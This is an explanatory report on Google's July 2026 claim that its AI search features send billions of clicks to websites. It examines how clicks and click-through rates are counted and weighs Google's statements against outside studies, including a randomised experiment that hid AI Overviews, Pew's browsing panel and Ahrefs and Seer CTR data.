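# Google's July 2026 claim that AI search sends "billions of clicks" to websites every week

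## AI Overviews, AI Mode and how search clicks are counted

Google Search now answers many queries with AI-generated text, which appears above the list of links or replaces it. Because this text can answer a question on Google's own page, website owners ask whether anyone still clicks through to their sites. On July 17, 2026, Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president of Knowledge and Information, replied that the AI features in Search send billions of clicks to websites every week. He gave no exact count, method or data. The trade publication Search Engine Journal objected in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside the company could check the figure. On December 1, 2026, Google began showing site owners the clicks their own sites get from these features, which makes some checking possible.

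### What the searcher sees

"AI features" is Google's collective name for AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar functions. An AI Overview is a summary with links at the top of the ordinary results page. Google's systems decide query by query whether to show one, and searchers can't turn the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. A searcher who wants only text links has to pick the "Web" filter after each search. Google writes in *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, that AI Overviews "often don't trigger", because its systems show one only where they judge that it adds something to classic Search.

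Below the summary, the page still shows advertisements and organic results, which are unpaid links. A site can therefore appear twice on the same page, in the summary and in the organic results, and get clicks from either place.

AI Mode replaces the list of results with an AI answer that contains links. The searcher can type, speak or upload an image, then ask follow-up questions. To write the answer, the system splits the question into subtopics and searches for them all at the same time, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". A question about moving to a new town, for example, might trigger separate searches on rents, schools and trains. If the system's confidence in an AI answer is too low, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead.

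AI Overviews and AI Mode are closely connected. On a phone, a searcher who selects "Show more" under an AI Overview and types a follow-up question enters AI Mode. In late November 2026 Google also changed the AI Mode button on its home page so that it toggles between AI Mode and ordinary search, according to *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (2026) by Barry Schwartz, who edits the search news site Search Engine Roundtable. A few days later, his *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (2026) described a card in AI Mode that looks like the first listing on an ordinary results page, sometimes with no AI text beneath it. Someone who types the name of a shop into AI Mode may now get little more than a link to that shop. Google presumably counts a click on that link as a click from an AI feature, although the person was already on the way to the shop's site.

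Google puts links in several places within an AI answer and keeps moving them. In May 2026, it added suggestions for further reading at the end of the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026). EMARKETER's *Google's 5 AI search updates aim to curb zero-click losses* reports that Google also began placing links directly beside the bullet points they support instead of grouping them. Search Engine Journal pointed out that one link may still stand out while another is one of many, or stays hidden until the searcher expands a section. Any page that Google has indexed and is allowed to show with a text snippet in ordinary results is eligible for these places, without the site owner having to apply.

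AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the text of the Google chief executive's speech at the company's developer conference in May. Google repeated both figures for June but has not disclosed how many people use both features, as EconoTimes noted in *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

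These figures count people, so they give little idea of how many searches the features handle. The research company SparkToro found that only 0.34% of US Google searches between January and April 2026 continued into AI Mode, while AI Overviews appeared on more than 20%, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026). The low AI Mode share conflicts less with Google's billion than it seems to, because Pichai's number covers the whole world and a single use in a month is probably enough to make someone a monthly user. SparkToro's data came from desktop and mobile web browsing, so it probably left out searches in Google's own app. Google also said in May that use of AI Mode was more than doubling every quarter, so a share from early 2026 would quickly become outdated. A monthly user of AI Overviews may also have seen only one summary and clicked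 on nothing.

### Impressions, clicks and click-through rate

An impression is one showing of a link to a user. A click is a click on that link which takes the user out of Google to the website. Click-through rate, or CTR, is the first number divided into the second:

CTR = clicks ÷ impressions

Clicks and CTR can move in opposite directions. Suppose Google shows a recipe site's links 100,000 times in one month, and they get 4,000 clicks, a CTR of 4%. A year later, Google shows the site's links in many more places, for a monthly total of 300,000 times, and they get 6,000 clicks. The site gets 50% more clicks, but its CTR has halved to 2%. An analyst who tracks only CTR could accurately report a sharp drop, even though the owner could accurately report growth in clicks.

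AI features make this sort of divergence more likely. Query fan-out lets Google show links to more sites alongside an answer than a classic results page would, but a reader who already has the answer may follow few of them.

Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* sets out different rules for counting impressions in ordinary results and in AI Overviews. An ordinary result earns an impression as soon as it is on the page the user has loaded, even if the user never scrolls down to it. A link in an AI Overview earns one only when the user scrolls or expands it into view. Because an organic result at the bottom of the page also collects impressions from people who never saw it, the link in the AI Overview will show a higher click-through rate (CTR) for the same number of clicks.

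In AI Mode, Google treats each follow-up question as a new query, so a site whose link appears in three successive answers can get three impressions from one person in one sitting. Search Engine Journal advised site owners not to combine impressions from AI features and organic results into a single click-through rate. That seems right to me as arithmetic, because the denominators measure different things.

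CTR also depends on whether the site owner views Search Console data by site or by page. If one panel on the results page links to five pages of the same site, Search Console counts one impression by site and five by page. One click on that panel then gives a CTR of 100% by site and 20% by page.

Google counts a click only if it takes the user off Google's platform, so a click that starts another Google search is not counted. If a user clicks a link, comes back and clicks the same link again, Google counts one click. Clicks on two different links count as two.

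A zero-click search is one after which the user clicks no result. SparkToro put the US share of these searches at 68.01% for January to April 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024, Tech Newsday reported. SparkToro's definition of a click is broader than Google's in one respect, because it includes clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube. A search that ends on Google Maps therefore doesn't count as zero-click, even though it sends no visitor to a publisher. The figures also depend on the data source. An earlier SparkToro study put the US share for 2024 at 58.5%, and the company urges care in comparing its studies over time.

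Like CTR, the zero-click share is a proportion, so it can rise while total clicks also rise, provided people search more. Pichai said in May that people who use the AI features search more.

### Why publishers care about the click

News and recipe sites earn their money from visits, which let them show advertisements and attract new subscribers. When a searcher reads the answer on Google's page and doesn't click through, the publisher can do neither, even though it may have supplied the material for the answer. In May 2026, Google partly addressed this worry by labeling results from publications the searcher already subscribes to. SparkToro's co-founder Rand Fishkin still thinks search rankings are worth working on, especially for searches that name a brand or a local business, but he suggested that many publishers may have to do more to reach readers outside Google.

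### Who can see which clicks

Google can count the clicks from its results pages to every website. Site owners can see only the small part of this data that covers their own sites, through Search Console, Google's free tool for tracking how pages perform in Search.

Until June 2026, Search Console did not report AI features separately from other search results. Google counted links in AI Overviews in the same totals as organic results, and in June 2025 it added AI Mode to those totals, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025). A site owner whose clicks fell could not tell whether the organic results or the AI features were responsible. On June 3, 2026, Google introduced a separate generative AI report, initially for a subset of websites. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports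 in Search Console* (2026), it showed impressions by page, country, device and date. It did not include clicks. Google added clicks and CTR on December 1, as Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026), so at the time of Fox's statement, site owners could not look up how many clicks AI features had sent to their own sites.

Some researchers outside Google use a panel, a group of people whose browsing a company records. Panel data can cover visits to any website and also includes searches that end without a click, on which Search Console gives site owners very little information. However, panel members may not search the way everyone else does. The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, examined 68,879 searches from March 2025, but it had to recreate the results pages in April to find out which ones had an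 AI summary, EconoTimes reported. Some of the recreated pages may have differed from what the searchers saw.

Ahrefs, which sells tools for analysing search traffic, compared the click-through rates of top-ranking pages with and without an AI Overview across 300,000 keywords, according to Search Engine Journal. A sample that large greatly reduces chance variation. But Google shows AI Overviews on queries it considers suited to them, and people might click less on those queries even without one.

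A randomised field experiment, also described by Search Engine Journal, avoids that difficulty. Researchers removed AI Overviews from a subset of queries and measured the effect on organic clicks. Because the searches that lost the summary were chosen at random, a difference in clicks can be attributed to the summary, at least for the people and period the experiment covered. Like a panel or a keyword sample, however, the experiment can't provide a direct count of all the clicks that AI features send to websites worldwide, which would require Google's own logs.

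## What Google had said about clicks before July 2026

Google has logs of these clicks, and for years its executives have described them in round numbers. The claim of "billions" a day goes back at least to December 2020, before AI Overviews existed. In *Organizing the world’s information*, the same Nick Fox, then a vice president of product and design, wrote that Google sent billions of visitors a day to well over 100 million websites (Fox, 2020). He added that this traffic had grown every year since the company started, but gave no yearly totals.

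Google used the figure again in March 2021 to answer reports that most searches end without a click to a website. The Weekend Leader's *Google refutes 'zero click' searches claims* (2021) quotes Danny Sullivan, the company's public liaison for Search, on why a search may end that way. Google gave the example of someone who searches for "sneakers" and then changes the query to "black sneakers". The first search counts as zero-click even if the second leads to a sale. Google also cited people who only want a weather forecast or who phone a restaurant from the results page. These are fair points about how to read a zero-click share, but Google didn't say how many searches fell into each group. It called the research behind the reports flawed and repeated that its traffic to the web had grown every year.

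### Links inside AI Overviews, 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on May 14, 2024. In the announcement, *Generative AI in Search*, head of Search Liz Reid claimed, without giving a number, that a page linked in an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would have got as an ordinary listing for the same query. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Sundar Pichai On AI Overviews Killing Web, Smaller Publishers* (2024), Google CEO Sundar Pichai told Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, days later that links inside AI Overviews have a higher click-through rate than links outside them, but he gave no number either.

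Reid was comparing the same page in different positions, while Pichai was comparing click rates for links inside and outside the summary. Both could be right even if websites as a group were losing clicks. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews, clicks and traffic impact* gives a reason: an AI Overview has fewer prominent links than a list of results, so the people who do click have fewer links to choose from.

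Suppose that 1,000 searches without a summary produce 500 clicks, spread over ten organic links, for an average CTR of 5% per link. Google then adds a summary with three links, which get 180 clicks between them, or 6% each. The ten organic links now get 220 clicks between them, or 2.2% each. Links in the summary have a higher CTR than links outside it, and higher than the old average, but total clicks have fallen from 500 to 400.

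Patel asked whether Google would separate these clicks in Search Console so that publishers could check the claim. Pichai said that was a question for the Search team. He also said a drawback of giving more detail was that people would design their pages around it.

### Traffic studies and "higher quality" clicks, 2025

By spring 2025, several outside studies had reported falling click-through rates. On May 21, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, Fox told the podcast *AI Inside* that some of these studies attributed losses to AI Overviews in a period before the feature had launched. That would be a serious flaw, but it doesn't apply to studies that compare months before and after the launch, such as the one Ahrefs published in April comparing March 2024 with March 2025.

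Fox also said that "the web is thriving", and cited a 45% rise in the number of new pages that Google's crawlers had seen, from April 2023 to April 2025. That figure measures how much people or their software publish, not how much anyone reads. If the number of pages grows faster than the number of clicks, the average page gets fewer visits. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving* (2025), Schwartz asked why Google wouldn't settle the matter by reporting the clicks separately in Search Console.

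Google was meanwhile emphasizing the quality of clicks more than their number. In March 2025 a spokesperson told the trade publication Digiday that people who arrive from an AI Overview spend more time on the site. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Said It Made Updates To AI Overviews Links In May* (2025), Schwartz wondered how Google could know this. Google probably judges it partly by how soon a searcher returns to the results page, which it can see. In April, Reid told the Financial Times that fewer people were opening a page, finding it wasn't what they wanted and leaving at once, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search boss*.

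Google's spokespeople didn't sound equally sure that visitors from AI search stayed longer. At a press session in May, an executive called the clicks "more highly qualified" but said Google hoped to see longer visits over time and had no data to share, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Search Delivers ‘Quality Clicks’ Despite Traffic Loss*. Search Engine Land's *Google shares 8 ways to be successful with AI Search experiences* reported that John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, wrote that same month that Google had already seen visitors become more likely to stay longer.

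Mueller repeated the claim in a video on July 1, 2025, and added that site owners might notice the difference in conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, PPC Land reported. Owners could look for this in their own data, but Search Console still mixed all Google clicks together, so they could compare only the average visitor from Google before and after. Mueller's claim also covered every click from a results page with an AI Overview, including clicks on the organic results below it as well as on the links in the summary.

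### Reid's post of August 6, 2025

A month later, Google set out its fullest case in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid wrote that Google was still sending billions of clicks to websites every day and that total organic click volume had been "relatively stable" year over year. She added that average click quality had risen and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year before. She rejected outside reports of dramatic falls in total traffic as inaccurate, saying they often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or changes that came before the AI features.

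She said this was because people were searching more, asking longer and more complex questions, and seeing more links on each page, which gave websites more chances to get a click. She conceded that someone who asks when the next full moon is may be satisfied with the answer and not click on anything, but she argued that people who want to explore a subject or buy something still click through.

In 2020 and 2021, Google said the traffic it sent to the web had grown every year. Reid made a weaker claim in the post, saying only that this traffic was holding roughly level.

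Total clicks could also stay level while click-through rates fell modestly. Google had reported that AI Overviews increased searches by about 10% in markets such as the United States and India. If clicks didn't change, that increase would lower clicks per search by about 9%. Searches would have to grow much more to offset a decline as steep as some studies reported.

Reid published no chart, count or percentage, as Schwartz pointed out the same day on Search Engine Roundtable. His stronger objection was that AI Overviews had been live in the United States for more than a year, so the year-over-year comparison was between two periods that both had the feature. Reid had faulted outside studies for their choice of dates, and Schwartz thought her statement had the same problem. He acknowledged that Google had greatly expanded its AI features during that year. A large effect on clicks might therefore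 still have shown up in Google's comparison, but the effect of the original American launch would not. A comparison with 2023 would have been more informative.

Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* called "slightly" and "quality" vague, unverified measures. Reid had defined a quality click by whether the user returned quickly, but she didn't say how many seconds counted as quick, so nobody could apply her definition to other data. Search Engine Journal asked which sites were gaining and which were losing. Lily Ray, who works in search optimization, asked whether the "flawed methodologies" Google had criticized included thousands of screenshots from Search Console accounts, which show Google's own data.

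The word "billions" couldn't show whether clicks had changed, because a fall from nine billion a day to three billion would still count as billions. The scope of the figure also varied. In December 2025, *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) referred to billions of clicks per day from Search and many other Google products combined.

### Quality clicks and bounce clicks

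A quality click, as Reid used the term, is one after which the user doesn't quickly click back. A bounce click is one after which the user returns to the results almost immediately. Reid spoke about bounce clicks to The Wall Street Journal in October 2025 and to Bloomberg in April 2026. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she told Bloomberg that a person who wants a single fact can now get it from the AI Overview, but a person who would have read an article for five minutes still wants to read it.

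In principle, a better mix of clicks can make up for a smaller number. Take a site that gets 1,000 clicks from Google, of which 600 are quality clicks and 400 are bounces. Suppose a quality click earns the site 3 cents and a bounce earns half a cent:

| | Quality clicks | Bounce clicks | Total clicks | Quality share | Income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% | $20.00 |
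| After, with more quality clicks | 630 | 270 | 900 | 70% | $20.25 |
| After, with only bounces lost | 600 | 300 | 900 | 67% | $19.50 |

In the second row, the site earns slightly more from 10% fewer clicks. In the third, average quality also rises, but only because there are fewer bounces, and the site earns less. A higher average therefore makes up for lost clicks only if the number of quality clicks also rises. Reid said that number had risen slightly for the web as a whole.

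If total clicks were roughly level and quality clicks were up slightly, as she claimed, bounce clicks can't have fallen by much overall. A drop in bounce clicks might explain losses at some sites, especially those that answer simple questions, but by Google's account the web as a whole had no large loss.

Reid also used "bounce" both for visits by people who land on the wrong page and leave unhappy and for visits by people who quickly find the fact they wanted and leave satisfied. Losing the first kind of visit matters little to anyone, but the second may have been worth something to the publisher, which supplied the fact and perhaps showed an advertisement beside it.

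Google published no data that separated bounces from other clicks. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* found none in the August post or in either interview. According to Search Engine Journal, Pichai told Patel in May 2026 that "bounce clicks are going down" and called this a natural evolution, but again gave no figures that publishers could check. By then a randomised experiment had found no measurable difference in click quality, according to PPC Land.

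### How sites can lose while the total holds

Google has a stronger case when it says that losses at particular sites don't prove a loss overall. If a news site drops from 100,000 clicks to 70,000 while a forum climbs from 60,000 to 90,000, their combined total stays at 160,000. In 2024, Pichai compared a website losing traffic to a restaurant losing customers. He said people may not have stopped eating, because another restaurant may have opened next door.

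Reid wrote in her post that people were increasingly clicking on forums, videos, podcasts and posts with first-hand accounts, and on in-depth reviews and original analysis. According to PPC Land, she told The Wall Street Journal that the shift was strongest among younger users and affected subjects such as cooking and lifestyle advice as well as news. If she is right, a survey of newspapers or recipe sites could correctly measure a steep fall in their clicks and still be a poor guide to total clicks from Google.

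It is harder to tell how much of the shift comes from users. Search Engine Land suggested that Google might be favoring Reddit, with which it has a partnership, and its own YouTube, although Google says the partnership has nothing to do with Reddit's prominence in search. It also acknowledged that people had been adding "Reddit" to their searches for years. Reid said Google had adjusted its rankings to show more of what users were looking for, so both Google's choices and users' preferences probably contributed. She gave no figures for any type of site and didn't say whether clicks to YouTube counted toward the total for "websites".

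### The numbers attached to link changes

In spring 2026 Google changed how it shows links in AI features and reported a few results. On May 6, Budaraju (2026), a vice president for Search, wrote in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that in early testing people were "significantly more likely" to click links labeled as coming from their own subscriptions, but didn't say how much more likely. Budaraju also announced previews that appear when a desktop user points at a link, because Google had seen that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads.

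Google gave a more specific number on May 27, when it extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The feature lets users pick websites they want to see more of, and Google labels links to those sites. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* reported that people were "twice as likely" to click through to a preferred source, and that users had picked more than 345,000 different sources.

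But the doubling figure predates the change. Stein and Zaidi wrote in December 2025 that people who pick a source click through to it twice as much on average. The feature then worked only in Top Stories, the block of news links on the ordinary results page. Google may have found the same effect in tests of AI answers, but it didn't say so.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search* noted that Google hadn't explained how it measured the effect or whether it had accounted for what users were looking for. Someone who picks a newspaper as a preferred source presumably likes it already and may have been about to read it more anyway. Choosing a source also makes it appear more often in Top Stories. If Google shows a reader a newspaper's links twice as often and the reader clicks on the same proportion of them, clicks double but the click-through rate stays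 the same.

The 345,000 figure, up from nearly 90,000 in December, is the number of websites that at least one person has picked. Google did not say how many people used the feature or how many clicks it produced.

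## What outside studies had measured by July 2026

Outside researchers don't have access to Google's logs, so they have either paid people to share their browsing activity or pooled Search Console data from many websites. By July 2026, several such studies had found that people click less when an AI Overview appears. The main estimates range from about 40% to 58% fewer clicks. They differ partly because some studies count clicks on every link on the page, while others count only clicks on the top result.

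### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

The best evidence comes from a randomised field experiment that Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). Agarwal works at the Indian School of Business and Sen at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone they accepted used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer as their only browser. PPC Land reported that 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 entered the study. The researchers excluded 19 people because they worked on a Google programme that rates the quality of search results.

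Each participant installed a browser extension, which recorded searches, clicks and visits for two weeks and randomly assigned the person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

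The extension recorded when Google tried to show an overview, even if it then hid the overview. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the two groups on searches that triggered one. They used the other searches as a check, since the extension changed nothing on them and the two groups should have clicked about equally often, which they did.

On searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when they could see it, according to PPC Land's account of the version revised on June 17, 2026. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports this as a 39.8% drop. The share of searches without any click to an outside website rose from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5% when calculated from unrounded figures.

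The April draft put these effects slightly lower, at 38% and 33%. It breaks down the clicks to outside websites as follows:

| Searches | Clicks per search, overviews shown | Clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| All that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
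| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Nearly all of the effect comes from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Moving them down might not bring the clicks back, because Google may already put overviews lower on queries where people were going to click anyway. Even with the overviews hidden, people clicked somewhat more on queries where Google had placed them lower.

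The last row is the most relevant to a claim about total traffic. Clicks across all searches fell by about 19%, far less than 40%, because most searches triggered no overview. Part of that 19% comes from searches without an overview, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Excluding that difference reduces the fall to about 16%.

The loss came mainly from searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. On searches for a particular website or for something to buy, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although the samples were also smaller. Google rarely shows overviews on such searches. They appeared on 53% of informational searches but only 6% of those aimed at a purchase or similar action, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. This fits Reid's remark that people who want to buy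 something still click through.

After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. People who lost their overviews clicked more, and people who got them back clicked less. Sen told the podcaster Eric Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that only about 60% of participants still had the extension installed by then. The swap is therefore weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it makes the result harder to attribute to chance differences between the groups.

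### Clicks on links inside the overview

An AI Overview takes clicks away from the organic results but also contains links, and the 39.8% fall is the net effect. Agarwal and Sen define outbound organic clicks as clicks to external websites "from anywhere on the results page", so a click on a source in the overview counts. They count clicks on advertisements separately, and those didn't change.

The overview's own links drew a small share of outbound clicks on searches with an overview. Radsch (2026) puts the share at about 7% in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, an opinion piece. Radsch is a critic of Google and served as discussant for the paper. Agarwal and Sen give about 8% in an article for ProMarket.

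The overview's links received 7% of the 0.37 clicks per search, or a little under 0.03. The ordinary results received about 0.34, compared with 0.62 when the overview was hidden, a drop of about 45%. They lost roughly ten clicks for every one that the overview's links brought in. Google could truthfully count the clicks on the overview's links as traffic from an AI feature, even though searches with the overview sent fewer people to websites than searches without it.

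Extra searches could make up for the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often people searched, but their estimate is rough. The control group averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and the group without overviews averaged about five fewer, with a standard error of almost nine. The 10% increase in searches Google has reported is well within that uncertainty, but it wouldn't make up for the loss, since it would raise 0.37 clicks only to 0.41, still a third below 0.62.

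### Whether the lost clicks were worth less

Reid had argued that AI Overviews mostly remove visits in which people leave almost at once. The revised paper tests this by looking at what people did after they clicked. If Reid is right, the group whose overviews are hidden by the extension should make more of these short visits, and its average visit should look worse.

Search Engine Journal reported that in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with the person going back to the results page. About 18% of visits in both groups ended within ten seconds without further interaction. Time on the site didn't differ measurably between the groups either.

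A rough calculation shows how far this result is consistent with Reid's explanation. About 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews were extra clicks that overviews would have prevented. If all of those had been ten-second visits, such visits would have made up about 51% of that group's clicks. If the extra visits had been only twice as likely as the others to end that fast, the share would have been about 25%. Even the smaller increase would probably have been noticeable with thousands of clicks in each group, but a difference of one or two percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

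The test provides less evidence about an earlier version of Google's argument, that people who arrive from a link inside an overview stay longer. Such links produced only about 7% of the clicks, so even a large difference among those visitors would barely change the average. The researchers also didn't measure sales, subscriptions or advertising income, and PPC Land notes that time on page is an error-prone measure.

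In a survey at the end, people without overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people with them, and said information was just as easy to find. Agarwal told Seufert that a survey taken after two weeks might miss small gains in convenience.

### AI Mode and the limits of the experiment

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group across all searches. The researchers call this result exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled or bypassed the extension. Those who stayed may have liked AI answers more than most people do, and so clicked less. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which tends to raise clicks per search.

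The experiment also made people use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a website they already had in mind, whereas ordinary users choose when to open it. The result is therefore better evidence of what might happen if Google made AI Mode the default than of how many clicks it sends now.

All the participants were Americans using desktop computers who had agreed to be monitored for pay. Radsch expects the loss to be larger on phones, but the experiment has no data on phone searches. In January, Agarwal and Sen registered a plan to study about 1,500 people for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). They ended up with fewer, which makes the results for particular types of search less precise.

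Data collection ended on February 10, 2026, three months before Google added more links to its AI answers. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that a different design might take fewer clicks from websites. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), a study of whether websites opt out of AI Overviews, reports that a second randomised experiment, which came out in August, also found a fall of about 40%. Because the two results are nearly the same, the first is unlikely to have been a fluke.

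### Pew's browsing panel and Google's reply

Before the experiment, the most prominent figures came from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and on 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to a page with a summary, and after 16% of visits to a page without one.

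Pew inferred clicks from a list of the web addresses each person visited, checking whether the next address after a results page matched a link on that page. For AI summaries, it checked only the first three links. Someone who expanded the summary and clicked the fifth source would normally count as having left Google for some other site, so the 1% may be too low. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it toward the summary, which may push the figure up.

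The experiment and Pew's study roughly agree on the share of clicks that went to overview links. Sen told Seufert that the experiment's share, 7 or 8%, was higher than Pew had found, but Pew's 1% is a share of visits. Pew's figures show one click in the summary for every eight on ordinary results, or about 11% of clicks, though the true share could be well above or below that because Pew rounded to whole percentages.

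PPC Land reported that Google dismissed Pew's study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The first complaint has some merit, because Pew worked from results pages recreated in April and must have put some searches in the wrong group. If those mistakes were random, they would have made the gap Pew found between the groups smaller than the real one. They could have inflated the gap only if they were related to how people clicked.

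"Skewed queryset" could mean that Pew's searches didn't represent Google's traffic as a whole, which is true, since they came from 900 Americans over one month. It could also mean that searches with a summary differ from searches without one. They do differ in Pew's data, where 60% of searches that began with a question word got a summary, compared with 18% of all searches.

Pew's researchers later dealt with part of the second problem. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) ran a regression that accounted for each person's general tendency to click, the query's length, whether it was a question, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. People still clicked less when there was an AI Overview. For short, simple queries, the odds of a click were roughly half as high. The difference shrank as queries got longer.

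The regression can't account for what people wanted from a search. Two four-word queries may look alike even though one person needs a single number and the other wants to read a long article, so Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. But Pew's drop from 15% to 8% is a relative decline of about 47%, close enough to the experiment's 39.8% to suggest that differences between queries don't explain most of the drop.

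The absolute click rates are much further apart. In the experiment, 46% of searches led to a click when the overview was hidden, while Pew found clicks on 15% of visits to results pages without a summary. Pew put visits to sites not listed on the results page in a separate category, and the experiment excluded people who rarely browsed or used Google. Neither study's click rate is a safe estimate for all of Google.

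### Click-through rates from site owners' data

Ahrefs and the marketing agency Seer Interactive used data on how often links get clicked. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) updated an April 2025 Ahrefs study that had found a 34.5% fall in the click-through rate (CTR) of the top result. The update again used 300,000 keywords, half of which triggered an AI Overview in December 2025. The other half were informational keywords that did not. Ahrefs compared their average desktop CTR with that of December 2023, before AI Overviews existed.

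The CTR of the top-ranking page fell for both sets. It went from 7.57% to 3.89% on the keywords without an overview and from 7.26% to 1.57% on the keywords with one. Law assumed that, had Google never launched AI Overviews, the second set would have declined in the same proportion as the first:

expected CTR = 7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) = 3.73%

The actual click-through rate was 1.57%, which is 58% lower than the comparison rate of about 3.7%. The drop was smaller for results further down the page, at about 19% for the tenth result.

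Law adds that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks that a top-ranking page could historically earn, but this misreads the calculation. By Law's own method, for every 100 clicks such a page got in 2023, it would have got 51 in 2025 without overviews, and it actually got 22. Overviews therefore don't explain 49 of the 78 lost clicks.

The 58% also depends on whether that other factor affected both sets equally. For example, on the kind of query that gets an overview, more people may have begun to ask a chatbot first and use Google only to check the answer. Search Console mixed links in overviews with organic results at the time, so the rates may not describe the ordinary top result alone.

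Still, the Ahrefs and experimental results are closer than they appear from the 58% and 39.8% figures. When an overview sat at the top of the page in the experiment, clicks on the first organic result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, or about 48%, a larger drop than for the page as a whole.

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covered 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026, across 5.47 million search queries and 2.43 billion organic impressions. On queries with an AI Overview, the organic click-through rate fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then rose to 2.4% by February. Seer had forecast a further decline.

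Two months of data are weak evidence of a trend. CTR on queries without an overview also rose between December and February, from 3.2% to 3.8%, so something other than overviews may have lifted both rates. But the rebound on queries with an overview was much larger, at 85%.

Seer's own data include a real case of CTR and clicks moving apart. The following figures are for informational queries where the AI Overview linked to the brand's website:

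| Month in 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September | 15,797,234 | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33,100,739 | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39,500,144 | 301,783 | 0.76% |

In October, the brands' impressions doubled while their clicks rose only slightly, so CTR halved. In November, clicks fell by a quarter while impressions kept growing, so Seer's description of clicks as flat over this period holds only for October. Seer doesn't know whether the extra impressions came from better content or from a change in how Google picks its sources. The later recovery in CTR could reflect fewer impressions instead of more clicks.

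Brands that an overview linked to got about 20,700 organic clicks per million impressions on informational queries, compared with 9,400 for brands it left out and 33,500 on queries without an overview. The link may well help, but the brands Google links to could also be ones people already know and would have clicked on anyway.

Seer's earlier editions aren't directly comparable with this one. They covered 42 organisations and only informational queries. According to PPC Land, the November 2025 edition reported a 61% fall in CTR on queries with an overview between June 2024 and September 2025. The 2026 edition adds 11 brands as well as commercial and transactional queries, so some of the difference between the old and new figures comes from the change in the sample rather than a change in how people click.

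For the 2026 edition, Seer checked which queries had an overview only once, near the end of the study period, and applied the answer to every earlier month. A query that got its first overview in autumn 2025 therefore counts as an overview query in January 2025 too. The figures track one fixed set of queries over time, and some of those queries may have had no overview for much of the year.

### Searches that end without a click

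SparkToro's 2026 study covers all kinds of Google searches, with or without AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. The study found that 68.01% of US searches in early 2026 ended without a click. The share with a click was therefore 31.99%, down from 39.55% in 2024. People would have to search about 24% more to produce as many searches with a click as in 2024.

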